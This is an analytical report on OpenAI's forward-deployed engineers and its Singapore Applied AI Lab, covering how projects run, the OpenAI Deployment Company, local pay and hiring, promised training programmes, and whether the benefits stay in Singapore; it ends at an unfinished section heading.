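OpenAI employs both solutions engineers and forward-deployed engineers (FDEs) in Singapore. The solutions engineers are "trusted technical advisors" who work with customers and the sales team, according to OpenAI's job advertisement *Field Security Specialist (Cyber Security Solutions Engineer)*. The FDEs build the system and are responsible for it from the first conversation about the problem to the launch.

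Other companies define the role differently. Orosz found that many startups offer an FDE to a hesitant customer to help close a sale, while some treat the job as technical consulting. The title is therefore not very informative unless the employer also explains who writes the software the customer will run.

Palantir did more than any other company to shape the role. It called its FDEs "Deltas", and until 2016 it had more of them than ordinary software engineers. Anjor Kanekar, an FDE there for seven years, told Orosz that he had worked on the final assembly line at Airbus. Some of his colleagues worked with computers cut off from outside networks, which they could not have reached from Palantir's offices. OpenAI set up its own FDE team in 2025.

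### A project from start to finish

Suppose a Singapore insurer wants AI to help with travel claims. The example is invented, but the steps follow how OpenAI and FDEs describe the work.

The engineers begin with a crash course in the client's operations, technology and compliance rules, according to Lee (2026) in *The hottest new AI job*, a Straits Times article. Sharan Thangavel, an FDE at OpenAI, told her, "You start almost like a student." At the insurer, the engineers would read the policies, sit with claims staff and find out who may see a customer's medical records. They would also look for undocumented habits, such as a phone call that experienced staff always make before they reject a claim.

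Next, they choose a problem. OpenAI (2026) describes a "focused diagnostic" of where AI could be most valuable, after which the customer's managers and staff help pick a few workflows (sequences of tasks, such as those needed to settle a claim). A good first choice is a common task whose results people can easily check. The insurer might start with delayed baggage claims and leave injury claims for later, because a baggage mistake costs less and is easier to fix.

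The model then needs the insurer's data on each traveller, so the engineers write software that finds the claim form, policy and receipts and gives them to the model. They may also connect it to other systems so that it can prepare a payment for staff to approve. They must carry over the insurer's access rules, or a junior employee could use the AI to read files they couldn't otherwise open. Much of this is ordinary programming. In its Singapore job advertisement, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, OpenAI asks for at least five years' experience in engineering or technical deployment and skill in languages such as Python, but not for experience of training models.

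Engineers test the system as they build it. They could take 500 old claims that staff had settled correctly, run them through the system and count the matching decisions. If 430 matched, the system would be 86 per cent accurate. The 70 failures would be more useful than the score, because the engineers might find that 40 came from missing receipts and 20 from confusion between currencies. They would fix those faults and test again, adding claims they had not used before, because the fixes might otherwise work only on the original 500.

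When the system is good enough, a small group of staff tries it on real claims and approves each decision. The engineers add guardrails, which are limits on what the system may do, such as a maximum payment. Yap Wei Yih, a Google FDE in Singapore, told Lee that he had worked on guardrails for a bank's AI financial products. FDEs also spend much of their time helping sceptical employees get used to the technology. OpenAI judges its FDEs partly on whether customers adopt the systems the engineers build.

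Finally, the engineers hand the system over. The insurer's staff need instructions, the tests and a way to notice when accuracy falls. They will have to repeat the tests whenever OpenAI replaces the model, since a new one may behave differently on the same claims. The FDEs turn what worked into tools and guides for use with other customers. The insurer would need a contract that clearly covers this reuse, because a method OpenAI developed there could later help a competitor.

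### How long projects take

Lee says projects usually take six weeks to six months. Tomoro, a British consultancy that OpenAI has since bought, said it typically took 8 to 12 weeks to go from concept to live system, and that it had launched a support agent for 110 million users in 12 weeks. Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's internal FDE programme, gave a longer range of months to years, according to *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, Zhao's (赵) Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. The ranges probably differ because some cover only the first live version, which can take weeks, while others include extending it across a large company, which takes much longer.

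Jarvis also said that a project usually has one to five FDEs. OpenAI has promised 200 people for Singapore, some of whom will be other kinds of specialist. Even if all 200 were FDEs and each worked on one project at a time, they could handle only 40 to 200 projects at once. The lab can therefore serve some large organisations directly, but most of Singapore's companies will never work with one of its engineers.

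Some of that capacity may also go abroad. OpenAI tells applicants for the Singapore FDE job to expect to travel 50 per cent of the time. Singapore is a single city, so this suggests that many customers will be in other countries.

### Two projects

Thangavel told Lee about a sports content platform he built in six weeks. Users can ask it questions, such as when the next football match is, and get personalized recommendations. The project shows how quickly an FDE can build something useful when mistakes do little harm. Lee gives no figures for how well the platform works or how many people use it. Thangavel may have built it at Palantir, where he worked before joining OpenAI.

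The risk team at BBVA, a Spanish bank, had spent months building an AI tool to analyse credit risk, the danger that a borrower won't repay. According to Zhao, an OpenAI engineer then showed the team a different design, in which some AI agents check the work of others. The tool's accuracy rose from less than 60 per cent to 80 per cent.

If accuracy here means the share of correct answers, the engineer helped the bank cut its error rate from more than 40 per cent to 20 per cent. That is a large improvement on a problem the bank's own staff had already seriously tried to solve. The error rate is still too high for a bank to sensibly let the tool approve loans alone.

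Zhao also does not give the number of test cases or explain how the bank decided which answers were correct. Fran Martínez López, who described the project, leads the transformation of BBVA's risk department, and BBVA has a financial interest in the success of OpenAI's services because it is an investor in the OpenAI Deployment Company. The case is good evidence that an FDE can rescue a struggling project, but one success described by a business partner can't show how often this happens.

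### Why AI companies pay for this work

AI companies argue that their customers lack the skills to use the models they already have. Arnaud Fournier, the Deployment Company's chief technology officer, said the gap between what models can do and how people use them had never been so large. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) compares AI to steam engines and semiconductors, and argues that such inventions create much of their economic value after companies find ways to use them at scale.

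Competition gives the companies another reason to use forward-deployed engineers. As the best models become more alike, it is harder to win customers on performance alone, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*. Liang (2026) similarly suggests in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* that the next stage of competition may depend less on smarter systems than on whether businesses can use them.

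The claim that adoption is the bottleneck benefits companies that sell help with adoption, which is a reason for caution. It also separates adoption problems from model weaknesses, though the two often occur together. The engineer at BBVA added checking agents because the first agents made too many mistakes, and a better model might have made fewer. Some of an FDE's work therefore compensates for the weaknesses of current models. Other parts, such as getting permission to use data and persuading staff to change their routines, would remain even with a perfect model.

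An FDE project can also bring in revenue long after the engineers have left. As an illustration, suppose the insurer's system handles 1,000 claims a day and the insurer pays S$0.50 for model use on each, or about S$182,500 a year. If two FDEs each cost S$200,000 a year and spent three months on the project, their time would cost S$100,000. OpenAI could charge nothing for their work and still take in S$100,000 from model use within seven months, although it would also have to pay for the computers that run the model. This is why a software company might accept a low profit on engineers' time.

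One successful system can lead to others. According to OpenAI, BBVA's staff created more than 2,900 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks) in five months, mostly on their own. An FDE can speed this up by showing a customer what is possible and connecting the customer's data to OpenAI's models.

The customer's interests and the supplier's may differ, however. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* sees no chance that OpenAI's engineers would choose a model from its rival Anthropic, even if it were better for the job. This is an analyst's prediction, but a reasonable one. Unlike an independent consultant, who can compare suppliers, an FDE from OpenAI has an obvious reason to start with OpenAI's models, and the customer may later find it costly to switch.

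Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research company Gartner, raised a different objection, that AI companies have the technical skill but lack access to boards and senior executives and can't discuss the wider transformation of a business in depth. OpenAI replied that it often talks to boards about AI strategy. But it has put US$150 million into a partner network that includes the consultancies BCG, Bain and Accenture, so it seems to accept that engineers alone are not enough.

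### How often company AI projects reach production

A system is in production when people use it for real work instead of a trial. The best-known estimate of how often AI systems reach production comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease, Raskar and colleagues, 2025), written for NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders in the first half of 2025.

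They reported that 60 per cent of organisations had looked at AI systems built for a particular business task, 20 per cent had run a pilot and 5 per cent had reached production. By comparison, about 40 per cent of organisations said they had deployed a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

Most of the organisations had never piloted such a system. Among those that had, one in four reached production (5 out of 20). Many news reports therefore misread the 5 per cent when they claimed that 95 per cent of AI pilots fail.

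Even the more careful reading rests on a small sample and on what people told the researchers instead of company accounts. The researchers counted a task-specific tool as a success only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, which a recent project could hardly have shown. NANDA develops technology for AI agents, and the report recommends systems of that kind, so its sponsors had an interest in the conclusion that existing tools were failing.

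S&P Global Market Intelligence, a research company, surveyed more than 1,000 people at companies in North America and Europe in 2025. It found that the average organisation had dropped 46 per cent of its proofs of concept, small trials of whether an idea can work, before they reached production. This figure is not directly comparable with the NANDA researchers' 5 per cent, because S&P counted abandoned trials, while the NANDA researchers counted organisations with a successful system. Trials that have not been abandoned may still be unfinished, and an abandoned trial is not always a failure, since a company that drops a bad idea after a month has saved money.

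Both surveys suggest that many company AI projects stall, but neither gives a reliable failure rate for Singapore in late 2026, and models have improved greatly since the surveys. Their figures also don't separate failures caused by poor models from those caused by poor implementation.

The most relevant finding for FDEs in the NANDA research is that about 67 per cent of projects with outside partners reached deployment, compared with 33 per cent of tools that organisations built themselves. BBVA's experience fits this pattern. The comparison doesn't prove that the partners caused the difference, because organisations that can afford outside help may also have better data, larger budgets and more committed managers.

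### The OpenAI Deployment Company

OpenAI launched its majority-owned Deployment Company on 11 May 2026, nine days before the signing in Singapore. Its partners are 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (companies that install and connect business software). The American investment firm TPG leads the group, which also includes Goldman Sachs, SoftBank and McKinsey.

The company started with more than US$4 billion, about 17 times OpenAI's minimum commitment to Singapore. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reports that the investors are guaranteed a return of at least 17.5 per cent, but their profits are capped. The guarantee means they take less risk than ordinary shareholders, and the cap lets OpenAI keep more of the gain if the business does very well.

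The investment and consulting partners can also supply customers. By OpenAI's count, they sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. An investment firm that owns a retailer or a hospital chain can encourage that business to hire the Deployment Company.

OpenAI staffed the new company largely by buying other firms. On launch day it agreed to acquire Tomoro, which had about 150 FDEs and deployment specialists and had worked for the supermarket chain Tesco and the airline Virgin Atlantic. The purchase needed regulatory approval but has probably closed, since Slaughter and May, a law firm that advised OpenAI, writes that the purchase "brought" the staff into the Deployment Company.

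In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, an applied AI firm whose founders came from Palantir. The companies did not disclose the price, and this deal also needed regulatory approval. Axios reported that the acquisition would bring the number of FDEs to "hundreds". Dina (2026), in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, interprets the purchase as a bet that helping companies use AI will matter more than better models.

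OpenAI's rivals are making similar investments. Anthropic and the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman have formed Ode, which has about 160 engineers and is part of a US$1.5 billion joint venture, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has announced US$1 billion for an organisation that will place thousands of engineers with customers.

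### Whether the Singapore lab belongs to the Deployment Company

Neither OpenAI nor MDDI has said whether the Applied AI Lab is part of the Deployment Company, but the available evidence suggests that it is separate.

When OpenAI launched the Deployment Company, it distinguished the new business from its own "in-house deployment teams" and said customers could work with either or both. OpenAI's Singapore job advertisements place FDEs in its own Forward Deployed Engineering team. A job board dates one of them, *Forward Deployed Engineer* (2026), to 7 May, four days before the Deployment Company's launch. OpenAI was therefore already recruiting its own FDEs in Singapore, and the lab looks like an expansion of that effort.

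The boundary is not firm, however. Zhao reports that OpenAI will temporarily lend some of its own FDEs to the Deployment Company. Before OpenAI bought Tomoro, the company opened its Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore and planned to hire more than 30 AI professionals there, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board. If that office is still open, OpenAI has two groups of deployment engineers there.

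The distinction affects who benefits from the work, because the Deployment Company's investors are entitled to a share of its profits but would have no direct claim on a separate lab's earnings. It also affects how outsiders should count the promised jobs, because OpenAI could reach 200 sooner if it included Tomoro's staff.

### Vacancies and pay in Singapore

The recruitment agency Randstad told Lee that it saw more than 400 listings for FDEs on Singapore job sites in 2025, up from 80 in 2024. Some of the increase may come from employers giving a fashionable title to existing jobs.

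The Straits Times found at least 35 openings on 12 June 2026. This single-day count is not directly comparable with Randstad's figure of 400, which covers a whole year's listings. If each listing stayed open for a month, 400 a year would mean about 33 open at any one time. The June count is therefore consistent with steady demand at the 2025 level and is not in itself evidence of further growth.

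The employers included Google, the Chinese technology company ByteDance, the telecoms company Singtel and two AI startups, Mistral AI and Cognition. Databricks, an American cloud company, already had about 30 FDEs in Singapore and planned to add more than 30 in 2026. OpenAI's target of 200 technical roles is therefore very large for this market, even if only half of them are FDEs.

Pay varies widely:

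| Job in Singapore | Pay before deductions | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| FDE at Databricks | At least S$20,700 a month | At least S$248,400 |
| Applied AI solution engineer at Tomoro | S$110,000 to S$170,000 a year | S$110,000 to S$170,000 |
| Mid-career FDE, Randstad's estimate | At least S$120,000 a year | At least S$120,000 |
| Software engineer, Randstad's estimate | At least S$90,000 a year | At least S$90,000 |
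| Business analyst, starting pay, Randstad's estimate | S$80,000 a year | S$80,000 |
| FDE at Singtel | At least S$5,000 a month | At least S$60,000 |

The Tomoro range comes from the job profile *Applied AI Solution Engineer*, which elsewhere gives the upper limit as S$165,000. The work closely resembles an FDE's because Tomoro's engineers build AI applications in small teams with the client's staff.

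The gap between Databricks and Singtel probably reflects different jobs under the same title. Databricks sends its FDEs to large customers, while Singtel's had so far built tools for the company's own human resources and marketing departments, which is closer to in-house development. Randstad's figures also somewhat exaggerate the premium for FDEs, because they compare mid-career FDEs with entry-level business analysts.

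OpenAI doesn't give a salary in its Singapore advertisement. It will have to compete with Databricks and Google for people who can both write reliable software and win the trust of a client's staff. Recruiters told Lee that this combination is hard to find. The shortage helps explain why OpenAI promised to train FDEs as well as hire them.

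## Promised jobs, training and services, and what has been delivered

The agreement's best-known promise is 200 technical roles. Under OpenAI's wording, all of these would be additional jobs, while MDDI's wording would include people already on the team.

Suppose OpenAI employed 40 such people in Singapore at the signing. Creating 200 roles would bring the team to 240, while expanding the team to 200 would add only 160. Neither announcement gave the starting number, but it was probably above zero, because OpenAI was advertising for an FDE in Singapore before the signing.

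The Straits Times followed the ministry and wrote that the number of such roles would grow to more than 200. The Next Web described a total of about 200 staff in Singapore, which is the weakest version of the promise because it would also count people in sales and policy. In its August newsletter, OpenAI wrote of "hiring" more than 200 people. That suggests new recruits, but the team could still end up smaller than 200 if some of them leave.

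A new job at OpenAI also does not always add a job in Singapore. If an engineer leaves a local bank to join the lab, the bank has a vacancy to fill. The recruiters Lee interviewed said suitable people were hard to find, so OpenAI will probably hire many of its engineers from other employers. Singapore still gains if those engineers do more valuable work at the lab, or if their old employers train replacements, but the gain is smaller than 200 new jobs.

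### Jobs in Singapore and jobs for Singaporeans

OpenAI can give a job based in Singapore to anyone with the right to work there, including permanent residents and foreigners with a work pass. Singapore's employment statistics often combine citizens and permanent residents as "residents", so if OpenAI reported that residents held 150 of the jobs, outsiders wouldn't know how many had gone to citizens.

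Foreign professionals usually need an Employment Pass. The government scores most applications using points based partly on the applicant's salary and qualifications and on the share of local professionals at the company, so an employer that hires few local people is at a disadvantage. But the system doesn't reserve specific jobs for citizens, and experienced engineers on high salaries should qualify more easily than most applicants.

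OpenAI's August newsletter introduces two members of its Singapore team, Jordan Seow and Sharan Thangavel. Both graduated from NUS, and Thangavel returned to Singapore after working in several other markets. Their hiring shows that people educated in Singapore can get these jobs. However, the newsletter doesn't give their nationalities, and because it is about a local university, OpenAI would naturally choose local graduates for it.

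The newsletter also shows that OpenAI had engineers working with customers in Singapore by August. It doesn't give a headcount, so outsiders can't tell whether the company is on course for the promised 200. They would need the number of staff in May, the number each year since, and a list of the job types that count towards the target.

### The office at Shaw Tower

In May OpenAI said it expected to take more office space in Singapore as its team grew. *OpenAI steps up Singapore footprint* (Rashiwala and Young, 2026) reported on 14 August that the company was said to be in talks to lease about 100,000 square feet in Shaw Tower, a new 32-storey building on Beach Road. The space covers five floors, almost a quarter of the tower's offices.

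OpenAI was still negotiating for about 100,000 square feet of office space on 20 September, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site ifeng summarised in *AI巨头新加坡抢租高端办公室，传统写字楼意外获益* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a signed lease since then, so it could still choose another building or a smaller space.

According to the summary, the office can hold up to about 800 employees, at 125 square feet each. The promised 200 people would have 500 square feet each, far more than an office worker needs, so OpenAI is probably planning to house other teams there too, or to grow well beyond the promise. It runs much of its regional business from Singapore, including sales and support for startups.

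A lease would fit what OpenAI said in May, but it wouldn't fulfil a specific promise, because the company gave no size or date for the larger office. It would be a stronger sign of commitment than the MOU, because a tenant that leases five floors usually owes rent for several years, even if it doesn't fill them.

### The training and public programmes

Besides the jobs, OpenAI and MDDI promised at least nine programmes. The table shows how firmly they worded each promise and what had happened by early December 2026.

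| Promise | How firm it was in May | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 technical roles | Firm, but the two sides counted differently | Engineers at work and hiring under way; total unknown |
| FDE bootcamp for mid-career software engineers | Firm, with no date or number of places | No known launch |
| Singapore chapter of the OpenAI Academy | Firm, with no date | No known launch |
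| Codex for Teachers hackathons | Firm, with no number of events | No known launch; OpenAI supported a separate hackathon for NUS staff |
| Tools for learning Mother Tongue languages | OpenAI promised to work on them with the government | Government teams were building them in May; later progress unclear |
| AIxTech training for technology workers | Firm, but a continuation of existing work | Progress since May unclear |
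| Accelerators for startups | MDDI listed them; OpenAI was "exploring" them | Progress unclear; OpenAI already offered startups other help |
| Workshops for small businesses | Both sides listed them, with no number | Grab workshops are similar, but have no stated link |
| Local content for SkillsFuture courses | Only MDDI listed it | Progress unclear; a new set of AI courses has no stated link |
| AI applications for public services | Only MDDI listed them | Progress unclear |

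"No known launch" does not necessarily mean "not delivered". A workshop for 40 teachers might not be reported in the news, and OpenAI set no deadline for any of these programmes. Six months is also a short time to design a course and recruit people for it. The bootcamp is the most noticeable gap, because the organisers of a new course for working engineers would have to advertise for applicants.

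The bootcamp matters most to the lab because it is supposed to supply some of the engineers. OpenAI called it a training programme for "local AI deployment talent" and, unlike MDDI, didn't limit it to people in mid-career. Neither said how long it would last, how many people it would train, what it would cost them or whether OpenAI would hire the graduates.

### Teachers, schools and language tools

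The school programmes are part of OpenAI's Education for Countries scheme, which Singapore joined on the day of the signing. OpenAI (2026) announced this at an education conference in London. Earlier members included Estonia, Greece, Jordan and Kazakhstan, and their results give some idea of what Singapore might expect.

In Estonia, more than 150 people in about 30 teams took part in a Codex hackathon, with OpenAI staff as mentors. They made classroom tools such as a coach that gives feedback on maths. In Kazakhstan, more than 84,000 educators completed training in using AI. These figures come from OpenAI and mostly measure participation. They show that the company can run large programmes with governments, but provide little evidence of whether pupils learned more.

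The Estonian programme may eventually answer that question. OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu, Stanford University and the foundation that runs the programme to study how AI affects more than 20,000 students, and it has promised to publish the findings. OpenAI doesn't mention a similar study in its description of the Singapore work.

The Mother Tongue tools are for the languages that pupils in Singapore study alongside English, mainly Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. OpenAI said in its London announcement that teams at the Ministry of Education and GovTech, the government's technology agency, are building the tools with OpenAI's support. It added that the ministry has been trying AI tools from several partners.

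OpenAI's work on AIxTech even more clearly predates the May agreement. MDDI wrote that OpenAI would "continue" its collaboration on the scheme, which helps technology professionals learn to use AI. OpenAI promised Codex for practice, optional online modules and sessions led by its experts. Codex access and new modules could improve the scheme, but what AIxTech was already doing is not an effect of the May agreement.

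### Startups and public services

Accelerators give young companies intensive help for a limited period. The ones MDDI described would offer technical advice and support to local and foreign startups. OpenAI has run an accelerator in Greece, where it chose 21 startups from 240 applicants, so a Singapore version is plausible.

OpenAI also helps startups directly, without an accelerator. Thomas Jeng, who leads its startup work in the Asia-Pacific region, told Cher in July that he spent much of his day prioritising requests. After a week away, he had 800 emails. His growing team had just over ten members. Demand is high, but the team serves the whole region, so its work is not in itself a result of the Singapore agreement.

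MDDI's promise of applications to "transform how citizens interact with public services" could affect the most people. OpenAI has some relevant experience, having worked on the Chat.Gov.SG chatbot before May. MDDI and OpenAI did not name the next service or say how they would judge an improvement. For a citizen applying for a housing grant, the time from the first question to a correct decision might be a more useful measure than the number of chatbot conversations, because a confusing chatbot can produce a lot of them.

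The May announcements also didn't name any bank, hospital or agency as a customer of the lab. OpenAI's August newsletter says that its two engineers help organisations in Singapore, but doesn't name them. The lab may still have projects there, since customers often want such work kept confidential, but outsiders have no Singapore project to judge it by.

### Free ChatGPT at the National University of Singapore

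The clearest result so far is at NUS, which announced a partnership with OpenAI on 11 August. All students and staff would get ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, from 31 August, according to CNA's *NUS students to get ChatGPT access; AI module compulsory for incoming freshmen* (2026). OpenAI said the university would first try it in selected courses, then expand its use where it helped students learn. The partnership also includes student hackathons and may include joint research.

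NUS made AI courses compulsory at the same time, as part of its own strategy. Undergraduates in all subjects must now take at least two before they graduate, according to The Star's *NUS makes AI courses compulsory* (2026). OpenAI's tools will complement the university's own AI platform, AI-Know.

OpenAI wrote that the collaboration "supports" OpenAI for Singapore, so at least the company considers it part of the partnership. It also fits MDDI's promise of training and research partnerships with the education sector. But neither May announcement promised free ChatGPT for a university, and OpenAI had already worked with the NUS School of Computing. It is unclear from the newsletter whether NUS pays for the access, which would make the deal a sale as well as a public benefit.

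The access may also change less than it seems to, because 94 per cent of students in the survey that OpenAI commissioned said they already used AI several times a week or more. The university version adds stronger security and gives every student the same tool, which helps those who couldn't afford a subscription. In the same survey, 95 per cent of students said they wanted more chances to use advanced tools on real university projects.

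Two examples in the newsletter are closer to that. Gao Bin, a postdoctoral researcher in computer science, and his team used Codex to build a system that regularly collects papers and other technical material into one searchable library. NUS lecturers used Codex at a hackathon, where one team made a tool that gives feedback on recordings of student performances. The lecturers built their prototypes quickly, and OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone still uses them.

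### AI courses and subscriptions for citizens

MDDI promised local content for courses under SkillsFuture, Singapore's national programme for adult learning. It did not say whether OpenAI would write this content.

On 16 September the new Skills and Workforce Development Agency launched more than 200 AI courses. Eligible citizens aged 18 and above who attend one get a premium AI tool free for six months (Tan, 2026, *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*, Straits Times). They can choose ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid plan for individuals, or rivals such as Manus AI (Oh, 2026, *New skills agency opens one-stop career hub*).

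The scheme seems to be separate from the agreement, although the two coincide. The government chose the courses and offers several companies' tools on the same terms. OpenAI and its competitors may all gain customers if people keep paying after six months. If OpenAI later supplies material for some of the courses, that would count towards the promise in the MOU, but including ChatGPT Plus among the subscriptions would not.

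### The Grab programme

On 23 September OpenAI and Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company, launched a training programme called GO Forward with AI. It will reach 30,000 drivers, delivery riders and merchants in Southeast Asia over two years. OpenAI says the programme will start in Singapore, expand to Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines by the end of 2026, and reach Malaysia and Vietnam in 2027.

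Fifty women who drive or deliver for Grab attended the first workshop, according to *Free AI training and ChatGPT subscriptions for Grab platform workers, merchants* (Koh, 2026). An OpenAI solutions engineer showed them how to speak to ChatGPT in several languages, compare business ideas and build a website without writing code. In exercises, they turned a rough drawing of an animal pin into a realistic picture of the product and tested how different prices might affect their earnings. The workshops in Singapore last half a day, and participants then get ChatGPT Plus free for three months.

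The promised workshops for very small businesses were meant to help people like Putri Aziella, a taxi driver in her fifties who wanted to leave driving in November and sell her baking. She told Koh that designing a menu and researching prices would take her "hours or months without AI". She spoke on the day of the workshop, so her comments reflect her hopes rather than any effect of the training on her income.

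The programme resembles the workshops in the May agreement, but the connection is uncertain. Grab's Ong Chin Yin spoke of "our collaboration with the Government", and a minister, Foo Cexiang, attended the launch. But Koh does not mention OpenAI for Singapore, and most of the countries involved are outside the agreement. It is safest to treat the Grab programme as a separate regional project whose Singapore workshops could also help OpenAI keep its promise.

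Training 30,000 people is an ambitious target. With 50 people in each workshop, OpenAI and Grab would need 600 workshops, or about six a week for two years. Larger groups or online classes would be faster, but participants would get less individual help. The free subscriptions would probably cost OpenAI little compared with its other commitments. Three months for all 30,000 people at US$20 a month would have a list price of US$1.8 million (about S$2.3 million), less than 1 per cent of S$300 million.

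### Whether deployment raises productivity

Programmes can reach their targets without making Singapore better off. The case for a national benefit depends on whether using AI raises productivity, the skills pass to local workers, and enough of the gains stay in Singapore.

The Ministry of Manpower's survey supports the claim about productivity, but with limits. About three in ten firms said they used AI, and about seven in ten of those reported gains in worker productivity. That is roughly 21 per cent of all firms, so most firms in Singapore had not yet seen such a gain, mainly because they weren't using AI.

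A survey of this kind records what employers believe. Few companies measure output per hour closely enough to separate the effect of a chatbot from that of new staff or a good year for sales. Managers who chose to buy an AI tool may also think it worked because they chose it. The share of firms reporting a gain doesn't show how large the gains were, because an employer can truthfully report one whether it is 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

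The firms that use AI are also a self-selected group, which probably includes many with good data, skilled staff and tasks that suit AI. Even if seven in ten of them benefit, the proportion could be lower among firms that have waited. But some firms may have waited only because they lacked the technical help that FDEs are supposed to provide, and the survey doesn't distinguish them from firms that are less suited to AI.

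A count of firms also doesn't show how much of the economy is involved, because a bank with thousands of employees and a shop with five each count as one firm. The lab can work with only a few organisations at once, so its direct effect on the share of firms using AI will be tiny. Its effect on national output could be much larger if its customers are big banks and hospitals.

Better evidence would come from comparing similar teams. For example, a hospital could introduce a system for writing discharge summaries on five wards in January and on five similar wards in July. From January to June, it could measure how long doctors on all ten wards spent on the summaries and how many errors they made. The difference between the two groups would be a fair estimate of the system's effect. If the lab's customers published a few such comparisons, Singapore would learn far more about the lab's value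 from them than from a general survey.

### Whether skills pass to local workers

Some local workers will learn from the lab by attending the bootcamp, and others by working beside forward-deployed engineers on a project. Others will learn from OpenAI engineers who later join local companies or start their own. This last route may be the most valuable, because people who have built many systems know which approaches fail, but it is also the slowest and depends on those engineers staying in Singapore.

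What the training teaches matters as much as how many people attend. Engineers can use skills such as preparing data, testing a model's answers and limiting what an AI agent may do with any supplier's products, while knowledge of Codex's menus and settings is useful only as long as the product stays the same. The May announcements mention both "real-world AI systems" and access to OpenAI's tools, but include no syllabus to show how much of the training covers each.

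Gao's project at NUS is a good example of people gaining usable skills, since his team solved its own problem without an OpenAI engineer building the system. But he is a computer scientist, so he started with far more technical knowledge than a typical office worker. By contrast, half a day with ChatGPT can help a driver start using it, but won't prepare her for a technical job.

Attendance figures will therefore be a poor test of this claim. A better test for the bootcamp would be where graduates work a year later and whether they build AI systems there. For a hospital or bank, a good test is whether its own staff can repair and extend the system after the FDEs leave. Neither OpenAI nor MDDI promised in May to publish such results.

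### Whether the gains stay in Singapore

The insurer in the earlier example would pay OpenAI S$182,500 a year for model use. Suppose its new claims system saved S$500,000 in staff time each year. After paying OpenAI, the insurer would have S$317,500 left, before maintenance costs. It could use the money to raise wages, lower prices or pay its shareholders, some of whom may live abroad. Singapore would probably still gain, but by less than the full saving.

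The benefit also depends on how the insurer uses the time saved. If claims staff use that time to settle difficult cases faster, customers benefit and the staff keep their jobs. If the insurer cuts jobs, the country gains only to the extent that those people find other useful work. At the Grab launch, Foo acknowledged that people worry about whether everyone will share the benefits, and said AI must not create opportunities only for "a small group of technological experts".

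The lab's wages are a more direct local gain. Its staff will pay rent, shop and normally pay tax in Singapore, whatever their nationality. FDEs who spend half their time travelling will do much of their work for customers in other countries, so much of the productivity gain would go abroad, though Singapore would keep the wages and some of the expertise. This is normal for a regional hub and can still benefit the host economy.

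Some of the spending will also push up office rents, which benefits landlords but raises costs for other companies in the district. According to the ifeng summary, only 3.1 per cent of Singapore's most sought-after office space was empty in September, the lowest share in 13 years, and property specialists expected rents in the centre to rise by as much as 10 per cent over the next year. Anthropic and Databricks were also expanding, so OpenAI is only one cause of the expected increase.

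The agreement's benefits include only gains that would not have happened without it. OpenAI was hiring forward-deployed engineers in Singapore before it signed, had worked with NUS and the government, and had commercial reasons to expand. It would probably still have employed some engineers there and sold its models to the same banks. The agreement may have brought more jobs, or brought them sooner, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how many without a starting headcount or an earlier hiring plan.

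## Why OpenAI and Singapore chose each other

A regional hub is an office from which a company serves customers, or runs its own operations, in several countries. A home-market office serves the country it is in. An OpenAI engineer in Singapore who builds a system for a local hospital does home-market work, while one who flies to Jakarta to help an Indonesian bank does hub work.

Many cases fall in between, because multinational companies often run their Asian business from Singapore. If one of them hires OpenAI to build a tool for staff in ten countries, OpenAI makes the sale in Singapore, but most of the tool's users are abroad. Some hub jobs don't involve customers, such as head of accounting for Asia-Pacific, one of the first four posts that Anthropic advertised in Singapore (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic looks to set up shop in Singapore*).

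### OpenAI's Singapore office since 2024

In October 2024, OpenAI called Singapore "a hub" and said its new team there would serve customers and partners across Asia-Pacific. Its Singapore office opened the next month and was its second in the region, after Tokyo.

OpenAI started small in Singapore, with plans to hire five to ten people before 2025 for roles including sales, security and solutions engineering, according to The Star's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI to set up office in Singapore* (2024). It also offered up to US$1 million, in a partnership with AI Singapore, for resources to help AI models reflect Southeast Asia's languages and cultures. Its 2026 commitment is more than 230 times that amount.

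Oliver Jay, who runs OpenAI's international business from Singapore, told EDB that the city "stood out quickly" when the company looked for a base in the region, because people there used ChatGPT at one of the highest rates per person in the world. OpenAI also said that weekly users there had doubled since the start of 2024.

High use per person shows that people are willing to try a product, but not that the market is large. If 40 per cent of Singapore's roughly six million people used ChatGPT every week, it would have 2.4 million weekly users there. If only 5 per cent of Indonesia's roughly 280 million people did, it would have 14 million. Singapore's use per person is therefore a better reason to test products there than to expect most of the region's revenue to come from there.

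OpenAI had customers in Singapore before it had an office there. The Star reported that the government used OpenAI's technology in Pair, an AI assistant for civil servants. Grab was another early partner, and its agreement gave it access to OpenAI's technical expertise for products specific to Southeast Asia, according to Fortune (2024). Jay had sat on Grab's board.

In April 2025 Singapore Airlines became OpenAI's first airline customer. The airline planned to use the models in customer service, operations and office work, and said it wanted early and customised access to new AI. Circles, a Singapore telecoms company, chose OpenAI to help build a new platform because OpenAI was "willing to build with us", Circles vice-president Gaurav Tandon said in an article carried by EDB. Both companies wanted close technical help as well as software, so OpenAI had evidence of local demand for the lab's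 kind of work a year before it announced the lab.

In 2025 OpenAI announced offices in Seoul, New Delhi and Sydney, which can serve many customers in South Korea, India and Australia. Southeast Asia is therefore the most natural territory for its engineers in Singapore.

### Whether Singapore alone could justify 200 engineers

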